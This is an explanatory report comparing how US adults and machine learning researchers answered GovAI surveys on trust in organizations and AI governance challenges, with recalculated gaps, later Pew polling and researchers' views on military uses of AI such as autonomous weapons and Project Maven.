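# How machine learning researchers and the US public differ on AI governance

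## The surveys and how their answers can be compared

AI governance means the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In 2018 and 2019 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford, asked similar questions about it in surveys of US adults and of researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Both groups rated how much they trusted organizations such as Google and the United Nations to act in the public's interest with AI. They also rated how important it is to manage each of 13 problems, or "governance challenges", such as cyber attacks and biased hiring software. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) compared the two groups' answers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

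Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers' views matter because people close to the technology can spot new risks, build technical remedies and choose employers whose values they share. They can also protest, as more than 3,000 Google employees did in 2018 when they signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense. Google decided not to renew the contract. The public exerts influence more slowly, through politics. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) note that public opinion has shaped American policy on immigration, trade and climate change, and they expect its influence on AI policy to grow.

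### The public survey

The polling firm YouGov ran the public survey online between June 6 and 14, 2018. It interviewed 2,387 members of its respondent panel and kept the 2,000 who best matched a target sample of US adults on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers by those traits, region and 2016 presidential vote so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the adult population. Matching and weighting correct for little beyond these traits. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education, the weights will not remove that difference.

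Each person saw five of the 13 governance challenges, picked at random, and two random sets of five organizations. For one set, they rated how much confidence they had in each organization to develop AI in the best interests of the public (the develop question). For the other, they rated their confidence in each organization to manage the development and use of AI (the manage question). Answers ranged from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal of confidence).

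Zhang and Dafoe say that each question covered 15 organizations, but the questionnaire in their first report on the survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists only 13 under the manage question. The shorter list must be complete, because its answer counts add up to exactly 10,000, or five for each of 2,000 people. The random draw gave each organization between 597 and 827 ratings on each question, and each challenge between 738 and 807.

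### The researcher survey

Between September 16 and October 13, 2019, GovAI surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) or ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), the two largest general conferences in the field. Some had papers at the 2018 meetings, while others had papers at the 2015 meetings and had already taken part in a 2016 survey. GovAI emailed 3,030 people and offered a $250 gift card to one in ten respondents, chosen by lottery. Of those emailed, 524 people, or 17 percent, completed at least part of the survey.

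Fewer researchers answered the questions used here, with 430 rating governance challenges and 434 rating organizations. They too saw random subsets, so each challenge has between 147 and 179 ratings and most organizations have between 99 and 134. For the US military, the main comparison uses 56 researchers working in the United States. The researchers' averages are therefore much less precise than the public's, and they account for most of the random error in any comparison.

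A 17 percent response rate raises the worry that the people who answered were unusual. To check, Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on a random sample of 446 researchers who had not answered. The two groups were almost equally male (91 percent of respondents, 89 percent of non-respondents). Among respondents 54 percent worked in North America, against 59 percent of non-respondents. The clearer differences concern careers. Eighty percent of respondents worked in academia, against 68 percent of non-respondents, and a third were still doctoral students, against a fifth. Respondents also had a lower average h-index, 14.4 against 19.7. (A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers that other papers have each cited at least 14 times.)

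Zhang and colleagues conclude that they see no "concerning levels of response bias". Their tables support this, at least for the overrepresentation of academics. Average ratings from university and industry researchers differ by at most 0.21 on any governance challenge and at most 0.46 on any organization. Moving 12 percent of the sample from universities to companies would therefore shift an average by at most about 0.03 for a challenge and 0.06 for an organization. But non-respondents' opinions are unknown. Researchers who care about AI policy may have been more willing to finish the survey, and a comparison of job titles and citation counts would not reveal that.

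GovAI did not release the researchers' individual answers because it had promised them privacy, and the pool is small enough that a reader might recognize someone from a country, a workplace and a citation count. Anyone outside the project has to work from the published averages and breakdowns. These include a table of trust ratings for researchers who work in the United States. The importance ratings are broken down by where researchers took their first degree and by workplace type, but not by the country where they work.

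### Computing a gap

A reader can still compare the two groups' answers using the averages, standard errors and question texts. A standard error is the expected size of the random error in an average that comes from surveying a sample instead of everyone.

1. Match the items. Find the organization or challenge that both groups rated, and note which of the public's two trust questions supplies the figure.
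2. Subtract the public's mean rating from the researchers' mean rating. The result is the gap. A negative gap means that researchers rated the item lower.
3. Combine the two standard errors, SE_R for the researchers and SE_P for the public: SE = √(SE_R² + SE_P²). The squares add because the samples are separate, so that an unlucky draw in one has no bearing on the other.
4. Take the gap plus or minus 1.96 × SE. This is the 95 percent interval: if GovAI could repeat both surveys many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true gap between the two populations.
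5. Ask whether wording, answer format, sample or date could have produced the gap.

On data privacy, for example, researchers gave a mean rating of 2.55 (standard error 0.05) and the public gave 2.62 (standard error 0.03). The gap, researchers minus public, is −0.07. Its standard error is √(0.0025 + 0.0009), or about 0.058, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.04. Because this interval includes zero, the surveys are not good evidence that the groups differ on data privacy.

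The same arithmetic shows roughly how large a gap must be for the surveys to detect it. With standard errors like these, a gap on a governance challenge must exceed about 0.11 for its confidence interval to exclude zero. For a typical organization, the standard errors are nearer 0.07 and 0.04, so the gap must exceed about 0.16. Smaller disagreements may well exist, but these samples are too small to detect them.

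Comparing many items at once carries the opposite risk, that a chance difference will look real. If the two groups agreed perfectly on all 13 challenges and the random errors in the 13 gaps were independent, there would still be about a 49 percent chance that at least one interval excluded zero. Replacing 1.96 with about 2.9 lowers that chance to 5 percent. A gap whose interval excludes zero with 1.96 but not with 2.9 deserves some suspicion.

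The two groups' trust ratings cannot be matched exactly. The researchers answered one question, about organizations "in a position to strongly shape" advanced AI, while the public answered two, about developing AI and managing it. For seven of the organizations listed, including the big American tech companies, Zhang and colleagues also reported one combined public figure, described as the average of the develop and manage ratings. The separate ratings are safer to use, because the combined figure is not always their average. Facebook's is 0.78, though its separate ratings are 0.85 and 0.91.

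Comparing the two surveys' questions takes judgment, since no formula covers the differences between them. The public read a short paragraph about each governance challenge, while researchers read a single line. Researchers rated the challenges on a slider that allowed tenths of a point, while the public chose among four labelled answers. A researcher could rate a challenge 2.7, but a member of the public with the same view had to round up to 3. Because most ratings were near the top of the scale, this may have raised the public's averages slightly. GovAI also asked the public, but not the researchers, to estimate how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people before rating its importance.

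The samples also differ by country and sex. The public sample consists of Americans, while nearly half of the researchers worked outside North America. Nine-tenths of the researchers were men, compared with about half of the public sample. After adjusting for workplace and country, Zhang and colleagues found that male researchers rated the challenges about 0.28 points lower than women and others did. The larger share of men among researchers therefore explains a small part of the gap between researchers and the public, a little over 0.1 of a point if men's and women's ratings differ by the same amount among the public.

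The two surveys took place about 15 months apart. YouGov questioned the public two months after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak, which may have affected its views of Facebook, although a pilot survey in 2017 had already found low confidence in the company. In March 2019, between the surveys, OpenAI announced that it would change from a non-profit into a "capped-profit" company, so the two groups were not rating quite the same organization.

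### What happened to "don't know"

Both surveys let people answer "I don't know", and between 11 and 23 percent of the public did, depending on the organization. GovAI replaced each of these answers with an overall mean. The published figures imply that, on the trust questions, this was the mean across all the organizations on the list rather than the mean for the organization in question.

The US military's rating shows the effect. On the develop question, Zhang and Dafoe report that 17.16 percent of the public had a great deal of confidence in the military, 32.19 percent a fair amount, 23.92 percent not too much and 14.40 percent none, while 12.33 percent did not know. Scoring the first four answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 and leaving out the "don't knows" gives a mean of 1.59. The mean across all 15 organizations is about 1.31, and assigning that score to the "don't knows" lowers the military's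 mean to 1.56, the figure GovAI published.

The procedure pulls every organization's trust rating toward the average, raising the ratings of organizations the public distrusts and lowering the ratings of those it trusts. The size of the change depends on the share of "don't knows" and on how far the organization's rating is from the average, but in practice it is small. Recalculating all 28 of the public's trust ratings from the published percentages, without the "don't knows", changes none of them by more than about 0.06. The biggest change is to Facebook's rating on the develop question, which falls from 0.85 to 0.79. Filling in a constant also makes answers look slightly more uniform than they were, which shrinks the standard errors, but the corrected standard error for the military still rounds to the published 0.04.

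The replacement's effect on the researchers' results is harder to check, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of "don't knows" for the trust and importance questions. For three questions about military research, the share was 4 or 5 percent. If the share was similar in the rest of the survey, the replacement changed the researchers' results even less than the public's.

### Later surveys

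The main later comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults between August 12 and 18, 2024, and 1,013 AI experts between August 14 and October 31, 2024. The adults belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. This is a firmer basis than matching volunteers to a target, although only about 3 percent of the people originally drawn took this survey, because the rest declined to join the panel, dropped out or skipped the survey. The margin of error for the adults is 1.6 percentage points.

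To find experts, Pew Research Center listed the authors and speakers at 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and removed those living outside the United States, which left 8,377 people. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them, and roughly 13 percent answered. The first invitations drew so few replies that Pew paused until the academic year had begun, rewrote the invitation and added a $25 gift card. Pew did not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the profession. The stated margin of error of 3.1 percentage points accounts for random sampling error but not for differences between the experts who replied and those who didn't.

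These experts are a different population from GovAI's. The 21 conferences include NeurIPS but not ICML, and they also include a conference on AI in government, others on ethics and fairness, and trade events such as The AI Summit New York. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the study, researcher Brian Kennedy explains that Pew wanted business, social and ethical expertise as well as technical skill, and that it kept to US residents to make the experts more comparable with the public. Restricting the sample to US residents improves on GovAI's design, but the results still depend heavily on the mix of experts. Among those at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Pew also asked its own questions and reported percentages, not mean ratings from 0 to 3. Its results can therefore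 show whether the two groups still disagree about related matters, but not whether a particular GovAI gap has grown or shrunk.

That would require putting GovAI's questions to both groups again, and a limited search found no study since 2021 that has done so. The closest is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which compares about 520 AI researchers with the public. It covers whether AI systems could have experiences of their own and what governments and developers should do if they did, so it doesn't repeat the questions about trust in organizations or the 13 challenges.

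## Trust in companies, governments and international organizations

Apart from the military, machine learning researchers and the American public differed most in GovAI's trust ratings on international and scientific organizations. Researchers surveyed in 2019 trusted the United Nations, scientific associations and research bodies run jointly by governments far more than the public did in 2018. The two groups were much closer on the US government, Google, Microsoft and Apple. Researchers trusted Amazon and Facebook less than the public did.

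The table gives mean ratings from Zhang and colleagues on the scale from 0 to 3. The gaps are calculated from the public's answers to the manage question because it covers "the development and use of AI", as the researchers' question did. It is also the only trust question on which the public rated the UN, scientific associations and the Partnership on AI, an association of tech companies, academics and civil society groups.

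| Organization | Researchers | Public, develop | Public, manage | Gap on manage question (95% interval) | Gap, US-based researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations | 2.12 | not asked | 1.35 | 0.77 (0.64 to 0.90) | 0.74 |
| Intergovernmental research bodies | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 0.81 (0.68 to 0.94) | 0.69 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | not asked | 1.35 | 0.54 (0.41 to 0.67) | 0.51 |
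| United Nations | 1.74 | not asked | 1.06 | 0.68 (0.51 to 0.85) | 0.71 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.34) | 0.32 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.15 (0.00 to 0.30) | 0.16 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.20 | −0.15 (−0.30 to 0.00) | −0.02 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.05 | −0.11 (−0.27 to 0.05) | 0.06 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.24 | −0.36 (−0.49 to −0.23) | −0.30 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 | −0.33 (−0.46 to −0.20) | −0.35 |

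GovAI gave the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as an example of a scientific association and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of an intergovernmental research body. Zhang and colleagues also give a combined public rating of 1.30 for bodies like CERN, which would make the gap 0.78.

Researchers and the public ranked these organizations in a similar order, with the scientific bodies and the Partnership on AI at the top and Facebook at the bottom. The main exceptions are the UN, which ranks fourth of the ten among researchers and eighth among the public, and Amazon, which ranks ninth among researchers and ties for fourth among the public. Many of the gaps between the two groups' ratings arise because researchers distinguished sharply between organizations, while the public gave nearly all of them middling ratings. Researchers' averages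 run from 0.58 to 2.12, and the public's averages on the question about managing AI all lie between 0.91 and 1.35.

### The UN and the US government

For the UN, the gap between researchers and the public is 1.74 − 1.06 = 0.68. The standard errors are 0.08 for researchers and 0.03 for the public, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0064 + 0.0009), or about 0.085. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.17 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.85. The stricter multiplier of 2.9 gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.93, which still excludes zero, so random error is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

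Researchers' and the public's average trust in the UN to manage AI differ by 0.68, about two-thirds of the distance between neighboring answers. The researchers' average is near "a fair amount of trust", which scores 2, and the public's is near "not too much confidence", which scores 1. In the public survey, Zhang and Dafoe found that 32 percent had no confidence at all in the UN and 6 percent had a great deal. The public's average for international organizations in general, with the UN and the European Union as examples, was 1.10. Researchers rated the European Union separately, at 1.98.

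The same calculation for the US government gives a gap of 0.94 − 1.05 = −0.11, with a standard error of √(0.0049 + 0.0016), or about 0.081. The margin of error is 0.16, so the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.05. Because that interval includes zero, the surveys don't show that researchers trusted the federal government to manage AI less than the public did.

The result depends on which public question is used. On the develop question, YouGov asked about the "U.S. civilian government", and the public's average was 1.16. Using that average gives a gap of −0.22, with an interval from −0.37 to −0.07, which would suggest that researchers trust the government less than the public does. But this comparison still mixes two populations, because about half of the researchers who rated the US government worked in other countries.

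### Country and sex

Researchers' apparent distrust of the US government comes from respondents working outside the United States. Researchers working in the United States gave it an average trust score of 1.11, while the published averages imply a score of about 0.78 among those working elsewhere. The gap between US-based researchers and the public is 0.06 on the manage question and −0.05 on the develop question, and neither gap can be distinguished from zero.

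The gaps in trust in international and scientific bodies remain when the US public is compared only with US-based researchers. These researchers gave the UN a trust rating of 1.77, slightly higher than researchers as a whole, and their gap with the public is 0.71 (interval 0.51 to 0.91). The gap for intergovernmental research bodies falls from 0.81 to 0.69, while the gaps for scientific associations and the Partnership on AI hardly change.

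This test is incomplete because a researcher based in the United States may have grown up somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues also break the ratings down by where researchers took their first degree. The 22 with American first degrees who rated the UN gave it a mean of 1.73, almost exactly the overall average. The interval for the gap is wide because the group is so small, running from about 0.25 to 1.09, but it excludes zero.

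The low share of women among researchers is also unlikely to explain much of the gap in trust. After adjusting for the organization rated and the respondent's workplace and country, Zhang and colleagues estimate that men gave trust ratings 0.12 points higher than women and others did, with a standard error of 0.08. If men and women in the public differed by the same amount, the two samples' different sex ratios would change the average gap between them by about 0.05 points.

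### What the two groups were rating

The difference in question wording is a more serious problem for the UN comparison. GovAI told researchers to suppose that each organization already had the power to shape advanced AI, but the public received no such instruction for the questions about developing and managing AI.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the researchers' question was meant to measure whether an organization would act with good intentions and integrity, assuming it had the power to act. An American who thought the UN well-meaning but ineffective could give it a low confidence rating, while a researcher with the same opinion, asked to assume the UN was effective, could give it a high trust rating. The assumption matters less for Google or Microsoft, which already had the power to shape AI. The wording could therefore widen the gaps most for the UN, scientific associations and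 similar bodies, which have the largest gaps in the table.

Seven organizations appeared under the same name in both the develop and manage questions put to the public, and their averages differed by between 0.06 and 0.16 across the two questions. If the researchers' wording had an effect of that size, most of the UN gap would remain. But the effect could be larger, because both public questions asked about confidence and neither told people to assume that the organization had power. Giving the researchers' wording to a random half of a public sample would measure this effect.

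The two groups also differ in how familiar they are with scientific associations. About 21 percent of the public answered "I don't know" for these associations, though the survey offered a short description of AAAI. Leaving those people out raises the public's average from 1.35 to 1.39, so the gap would still be about 0.73. Many researchers were judging their own professional associations, and their high ratings may partly reflect confidence in their colleagues. The public gave university researchers 1.56 on the develop question, tied for the highest rating, but GovAI didn't ask researchers to rate that group.

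OpenAI illustrates both kinds of mismatch. Researchers gave OpenAI, listed by name, a rating of 1.50. The public gave "a non-profit AI research organization (e.g., OpenAI)" 1.44 on the develop question. OpenAI adopted its capped-profit structure between the surveys, so researchers were rating a specific company with outside investors, while the public was rating non-profits of that type. The gap of 0.06 is too small to distinguish from zero, but it isn't evidence that the groups agreed about OpenAI.

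### The misleading average for tech companies

In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison of trust, the figure for "tech companies" is 0.98 among researchers and 1.33 among the public, a gap of −0.35 with a margin of error of about 0.08. Most of this gap comes from how GovAI built the two figures, so it is weak evidence that researchers distrust the technology industry considerably more than the public does.

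The researchers rated individual firms rather than "tech companies" as a group. Their figure pools 1,171 ratings of ten firms: Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. GovAI added the Chinese companies for the researcher survey, and they received low ratings of 0.69, 0.50 and 0.57. These three companies account for about a third of the pooled ratings. Without them, the researchers' average rises to about 1.18 and the gap shrinks to −0.15.

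The pooled figure also depends on the mix of companies and researcher nationalities in GovAI's survey. Researchers with first degrees from China rated their trust in Tencent at 1.59 and in Alibaba at 1.31, compared with 0.54 and 0.41 among those with American first degrees. They also trusted several American companies more, rating Microsoft at 1.90 compared with 1.38.

The public's figure has a different problem. YouGov asked about "tech companies" in general, and Americans trusted them more than the individual companies it named. On the manage question, "tech companies" scored 1.33, while Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon averaged 1.16. On the develop question, the scores were 1.44 and 1.24. People may have pictured smaller firms, or the industry's products, when YouGov didn't name a company.

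A fairer comparison uses only the five companies that both groups rated by name. Researchers gave them an average of 1.06. With the combined public ratings, which average 1.13, the gap is −0.07. But those ratings are unreliable. Facebook's is not the only one that differs from the average of the separate develop and manage ratings:

| Company | Public, develop | Public, manage | Midpoint | Published combined rating |
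|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Microsoft | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| Apple | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.22 |
| Facebook | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

All five combined ratings are below the midpoint, and those for Apple, Amazon and Facebook are lower than both of the separate ratings they combine. Weighting the questions by their number of answers can't produce this result, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain it. The published numbers of ratings for Apple also disagree, with 1,367 in the combined table and 1,472 across the separate questions. The error is probably in the combined ratings, since the separate ones agree closely with the published answer percentages.

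Researchers probably trusted the five companies a little less than the public did. With the separate ratings, the gap is −0.10 on the manage question, −0.18 on the develop question and −0.14 on the average of the two. The random error in these figures is somewhat more than ±0.06 because some researchers rated several of the companies. Among US-based researchers, the gap on the manage question is only −0.04.

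This average hides disagreement about individual companies. The gap is 0.19 for Microsoft and −0.36 for Amazon. Researchers' ratings of the five companies differed by up to 0.85 points, and the public's by at most 0.33 on the manage question. The two groups therefore differed less in their overall trust in companies than in how much they distinguished between companies.

### Confidence since 2019

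Pew's 2024 surveys partly show whether these patterns lasted. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the Pew study, reports that 62 percent of US adults and 53 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was reported by 59 percent of adults and 55 percent of experts.

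If both samples are treated as random, the margin of error for each difference is about 3.5 percentage points. The nine-point difference on government is clearly larger than that, and the four-point difference on companies is barely larger. In both cases, majorities of both groups lacked confidence, but the experts were slightly less doubtful than the public. GovAI also found small gaps for the US government and the big American companies, though Pew asked different questions and surveyed different experts.

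The gap between experts and the public on companies depends on which experts Pew reached. Sixty percent of university experts lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39 percent of experts in private companies. A sample of only university experts would therefore have been about as doubtful as the public, and a sample of only company employees would have been 20 points less doubtful. GovAI's 2019 survey found no such split. University researchers gave the five big companies an average of 1.09, and industry researchers gave them 1.01. Opinions in the two sectors may have diverged as companies began to sell AI widely, or Pew's industry experts, some of whom it found through trade events, may differ from people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML.

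The earlier percentages allow a rough comparison over time for the public only. In 2018, 60 percent had little or no confidence in the federal government to manage AI, close to Pew's 62 percent in 2024. The share was 45 percent for "tech companies" in 2018, well below Pew's 59 percent for "U.S. companies" in 2024. That rise may reflect a real loss of trust, but the change in wording could produce much of it, since the 2018 share ranged from 47 percent for Microsoft to 65 percent for Facebook when YouGov named a company.

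Pew repeated its questions in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share lacking confidence in companies was again 59 percent, while the share lacking confidence in the government had risen to 67 percent. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows how much party loyalty matters to these answers. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who doubted the government rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans who doubted it fell from 70 to 61 percent. GovAI conducted both of its surveys during Donald Trump's first term, so a change of president can't explain their results, but comparing experts and the public surveyed on opposite sides of an election could easily mislead.

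Other polls also find low confidence in the government, though the level varies with the wording. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polls in which 39 percent were confident in 2023 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36 percent in January 2026. In a 2025 Pew poll, 44 percent had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, according to The Washington Times (2026). That is more than could have expressed confidence in "the U.S. government" in either 2024 or 2026, perhaps because people find it easier to trust their country than its government.

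Despite doubts about the present government, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). In October 2026 the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate it. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and the AI industry, and 33 percent chose a new federal agency. AI companies and an international organization, such as one run by the UN, got 21 percent each, and 17 percent trusted none of the options.

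The public's preference for independent experts over international organizations resembles its 2018 ratings, in which scientific associations scored 1.35 and the UN 1.06. But Navigator's question measures which options people prefer, and someone can pick the UN without trusting it much. A limited search found no survey since 2019 in which machine learning researchers rated the UN, scientific associations or the big technology companies by name, so these data can't show whether the large gaps between researchers and the public on international and scientific organizations have lasted.

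## Military uses of AI

Researchers and the public differ more in their trust of the US military than of any other organization that both groups rated. Researchers working in the United States gave it a mean trust rating of 0.73, below "not too much trust". The public gave it 1.56, and rated only university researchers as highly. The gap is −0.83. With standard errors of 0.10 for researchers and 0.04 for the public, its 95 percent interval runs from −1.04 to −0.62. With the stricter multiplier of 2.9, the interval runs from −1.14 to −0.52.

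The interval is wide because the researchers' figure comes from only 56 people. GovAI asked only researchers working in the United States or China about the US military, and each had an equal chance of being asked about the Chinese military instead. The 60 US-based researchers who rated the Chinese military gave it 0.30.

### Possible explanations for the trust gap

Question wording may explain some of the gap. YouGov asked the public about the military developing AI, but not about the military managing it. Organizations included in both questions scored at most 0.16 points higher on developing AI, and subtracting that much from the public's rating of the military would still leave a gap of −0.67. The instruction to assume that each organization had power over AI may also have lowered researchers' ratings of the military, if they found that idea more alarming for an army than for a scientific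 association.

Comparing the military with civilian government removes much of this uncertainty, because each group rated both on the same question. The public rated the military 0.40 points above the civilian government, while US-based researchers rated it 0.38 points below the US government. The two groups gave civilian government almost the same score, so a general tendency to rate harshly can't explain why researchers scored the military so much lower.

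Researchers outside the United States also rated the military of the country where they worked (0.83) lower than its government (1.33), so the low rating isn't limited to the American military.

Researchers' backgrounds may also matter, though the groups are very small. The 17 researchers with US first degrees rated the US military 0.92 on average, while the 15 with Chinese first degrees rated it 0.56. Including only the researchers with US first degrees reduces the gap with the public to −0.64 (interval −1.04 to −0.24). Industry researchers rated the military 1.00 on average, and university researchers rated it 0.54. Because academics were more likely to answer the survey, the published gap is probably slightly too large.

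Researchers were also younger and more often male than the public, and these two differences probably have opposite effects. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 US adults, 70 percent of men and 53 percent of women had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military in general, as did 45 percent of people under 35 and 72 percent of those aged 55 or over. The average researcher in GovAI's sample finished a first degree in about 2009, so age may account for part of the gap.

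Zhang and colleagues suggest that the public's high rating reflects its general regard for the military. They cite a 2019 report by Rainie and colleagues in which 83 percent of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interests. The public's rating of NATO, a military alliance that includes the United States, fits this explanation. Americans gave it only 1.17 on the develop question, so they seem to trust their own armed forces rather than military AI as such.

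The public's general regard for the military carried over only partly to AI. The percentages from Zhang and Dafoe imply that about 56 percent of those who gave an opinion had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to develop AI. The public's regard also doesn't explain why researchers rated the military low. GovAI didn't ask researchers how much they trusted the military in general, so their rating could reflect a dislike of armed forces or a specific worry about what armed forces would do with AI.

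### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

Researchers' answers to more specific questions suggest that their views depend heavily on how the technology is used. GovAI asked each researcher whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on each of two uses of AI, chosen at random from three.

GovAI defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human activates them. The surveillance question was about tools that help intelligence agencies analyze images, video, sound and text. The logistics question was about algorithms that help the military buy, store and transport supplies, including weapons and food. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The percentages below are shares of everyone Zhang and colleagues asked about each use.

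| Use of AI | Researchers asked | Mean | Opposed | Supported | Would resign or threaten to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 306 | −1.30 | 74% (58% strongly) | 7% | 31% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 289 | −0.27 | 41% (20% strongly) | 28% | 11% |
| Military logistics | 281 | 0.46 | 14% (6% strongly) | 44% | 2% |

Although researchers had little trust in the military, they did not reject all military work. About three times as many supported logistics research as opposed it, even though the question mentioned moving weapons. Researchers with first degrees from the US were especially supportive of logistics research, averaging 0.77, but they still averaged −1.24 on autonomous weapons. University and industry researchers opposed these weapons almost equally, averaging −1.31 and −1.29. The 41 researchers with first degrees from China opposed them less strongly,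 averaging −0.89.

GovAI then asked the opponents of each use what they would do if their own organization began working on it, and let them choose more than one action. Of the 225 opponents of autonomous weapons who answered, 75 percent said they would avoid working on the project, 69 percent would raise their concerns with a superior, 61 percent would sign a petition and 42 percent would resign or threaten to. The 31 percent in the table is this last group as a share of all 306 people asked. A quarter of the 306 said they would speak out in the media or online.

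These answers probably overstate how many researchers would leave. Respondents could say they would resign without having to do it, and the option covered threatening to resign as well as resigning. Most respondents also worked at universities, where it may be easier to decline a project without giving up a job.

### Project Maven and the wider AI workforce

The Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that detects and classifies objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the project in 2018, but only "several" resigned in protest, according to Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*. In GovAI's survey, by contrast, about two people said they would resign or threaten to resign for every three who said they would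 sign a petition. The cases differ, since Maven was not an autonomous weapon and Google's decision to let the contract lapse gave unhappy employees less reason to leave.

GovAI also asked researchers about Google's decision. Fifty-nine percent supported it, 9 percent opposed it and 23 percent were neutral. The question mentioned employees' ethical concerns and gave no argument for keeping the contract, which may have raised support somewhat. Each extra point of opposition to work on autonomous weapons was associated with about 0.47 points more support for the decision, with both measured on scales from −2 to 2.

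Unlike a survey, the Google petition could not show what share of the company's employees agreed with it, let alone what share of the profession, because its signers selected themselves.

Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wanted to know how typical such protesters were. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies, and 160 replied. The two phrases in their paper's title come from respondents' reasons for and against taking Defense Department work.

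Thirty-eight percent of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. People who had worked for an employer with Defense Department contracts tended to be more positive. The chance to do interesting research was among the most persuasive reasons to take part. The most common reasons to refuse were the risk of causing harm and unease about how the department would use the technology.

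These results are compatible with GovAI's, although they look milder. Aiken and colleagues' main question didn't specify a use, while GovAI's most negative answers were about autonomous weapons. On logistics, the researchers GovAI surveyed were also more often favorable or neutral than opposed.

CSET's survey varied the purpose of an imaginary Defense Department project in an experiment. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian relief than on battlefield technology or back-office software. Zhang and colleagues cite the survey as evidence of greater opposition to battlefield work, but the preference for humanitarian relief over back-office software suggests that respondents weighed a project's benefits as well as its potential for harm. The battlefield project involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, so the experiment did not test opinion on autonomous weapons.

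In 2021, the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, surveyed 1,178 software engineers who were graduates of leading computer science departments or employees of Silicon Valley companies and defense contractors. CSET, comparing this survey with GovAI's, reports that 71 percent of the engineers were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision. Most were comfortable with many other military uses, such as managing battlefield supply chains and helping in natural disasters. A similar share of GovAI's researchers, 74 percent, opposed work on autonomous weapons, though GovAI asked about colleagues' research, while RAND asked how comfortable engineers were with a use of AI.

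Very few people answered either survey. Aiken and colleagues report a response rate of 4 percent, although CSET's later comparison puts it at 1.4 percent. The response rate for RAND's survey was 1.1 percent. Aiken and colleagues tested an invitation that did not mention defense or national security, and it made no discernible difference to the response rate. The subject may therefore not have discouraged people from responding, but those who replied could still have had unusual opinions.

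Aiken and colleagues also conclude from CSET's survey that AI professionals trust the US military less than the public does to develop AI in the public's interest. Only a minority of respondents trusted the military in this role. However, AI professionals trusted the US government in general more than the public did.

### The nearest evidence on public opinion

GovAI didn't ask the public about weapons research, employee protests or Project Maven, so the two groups can't be compared on those topics. The closest comparison is on the importance of managing autonomous weapons, which both groups rated highly. This doesn't show that the public shares researchers' opposition, because someone can want strict rules for a weapon and still want the United States to build it.

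GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in the 2018 public survey that came closer to the question of whether to build military AI. Everyone first read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some people then read one of three short news articles, and a control group read none. The first article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a National Security Council official. The second warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

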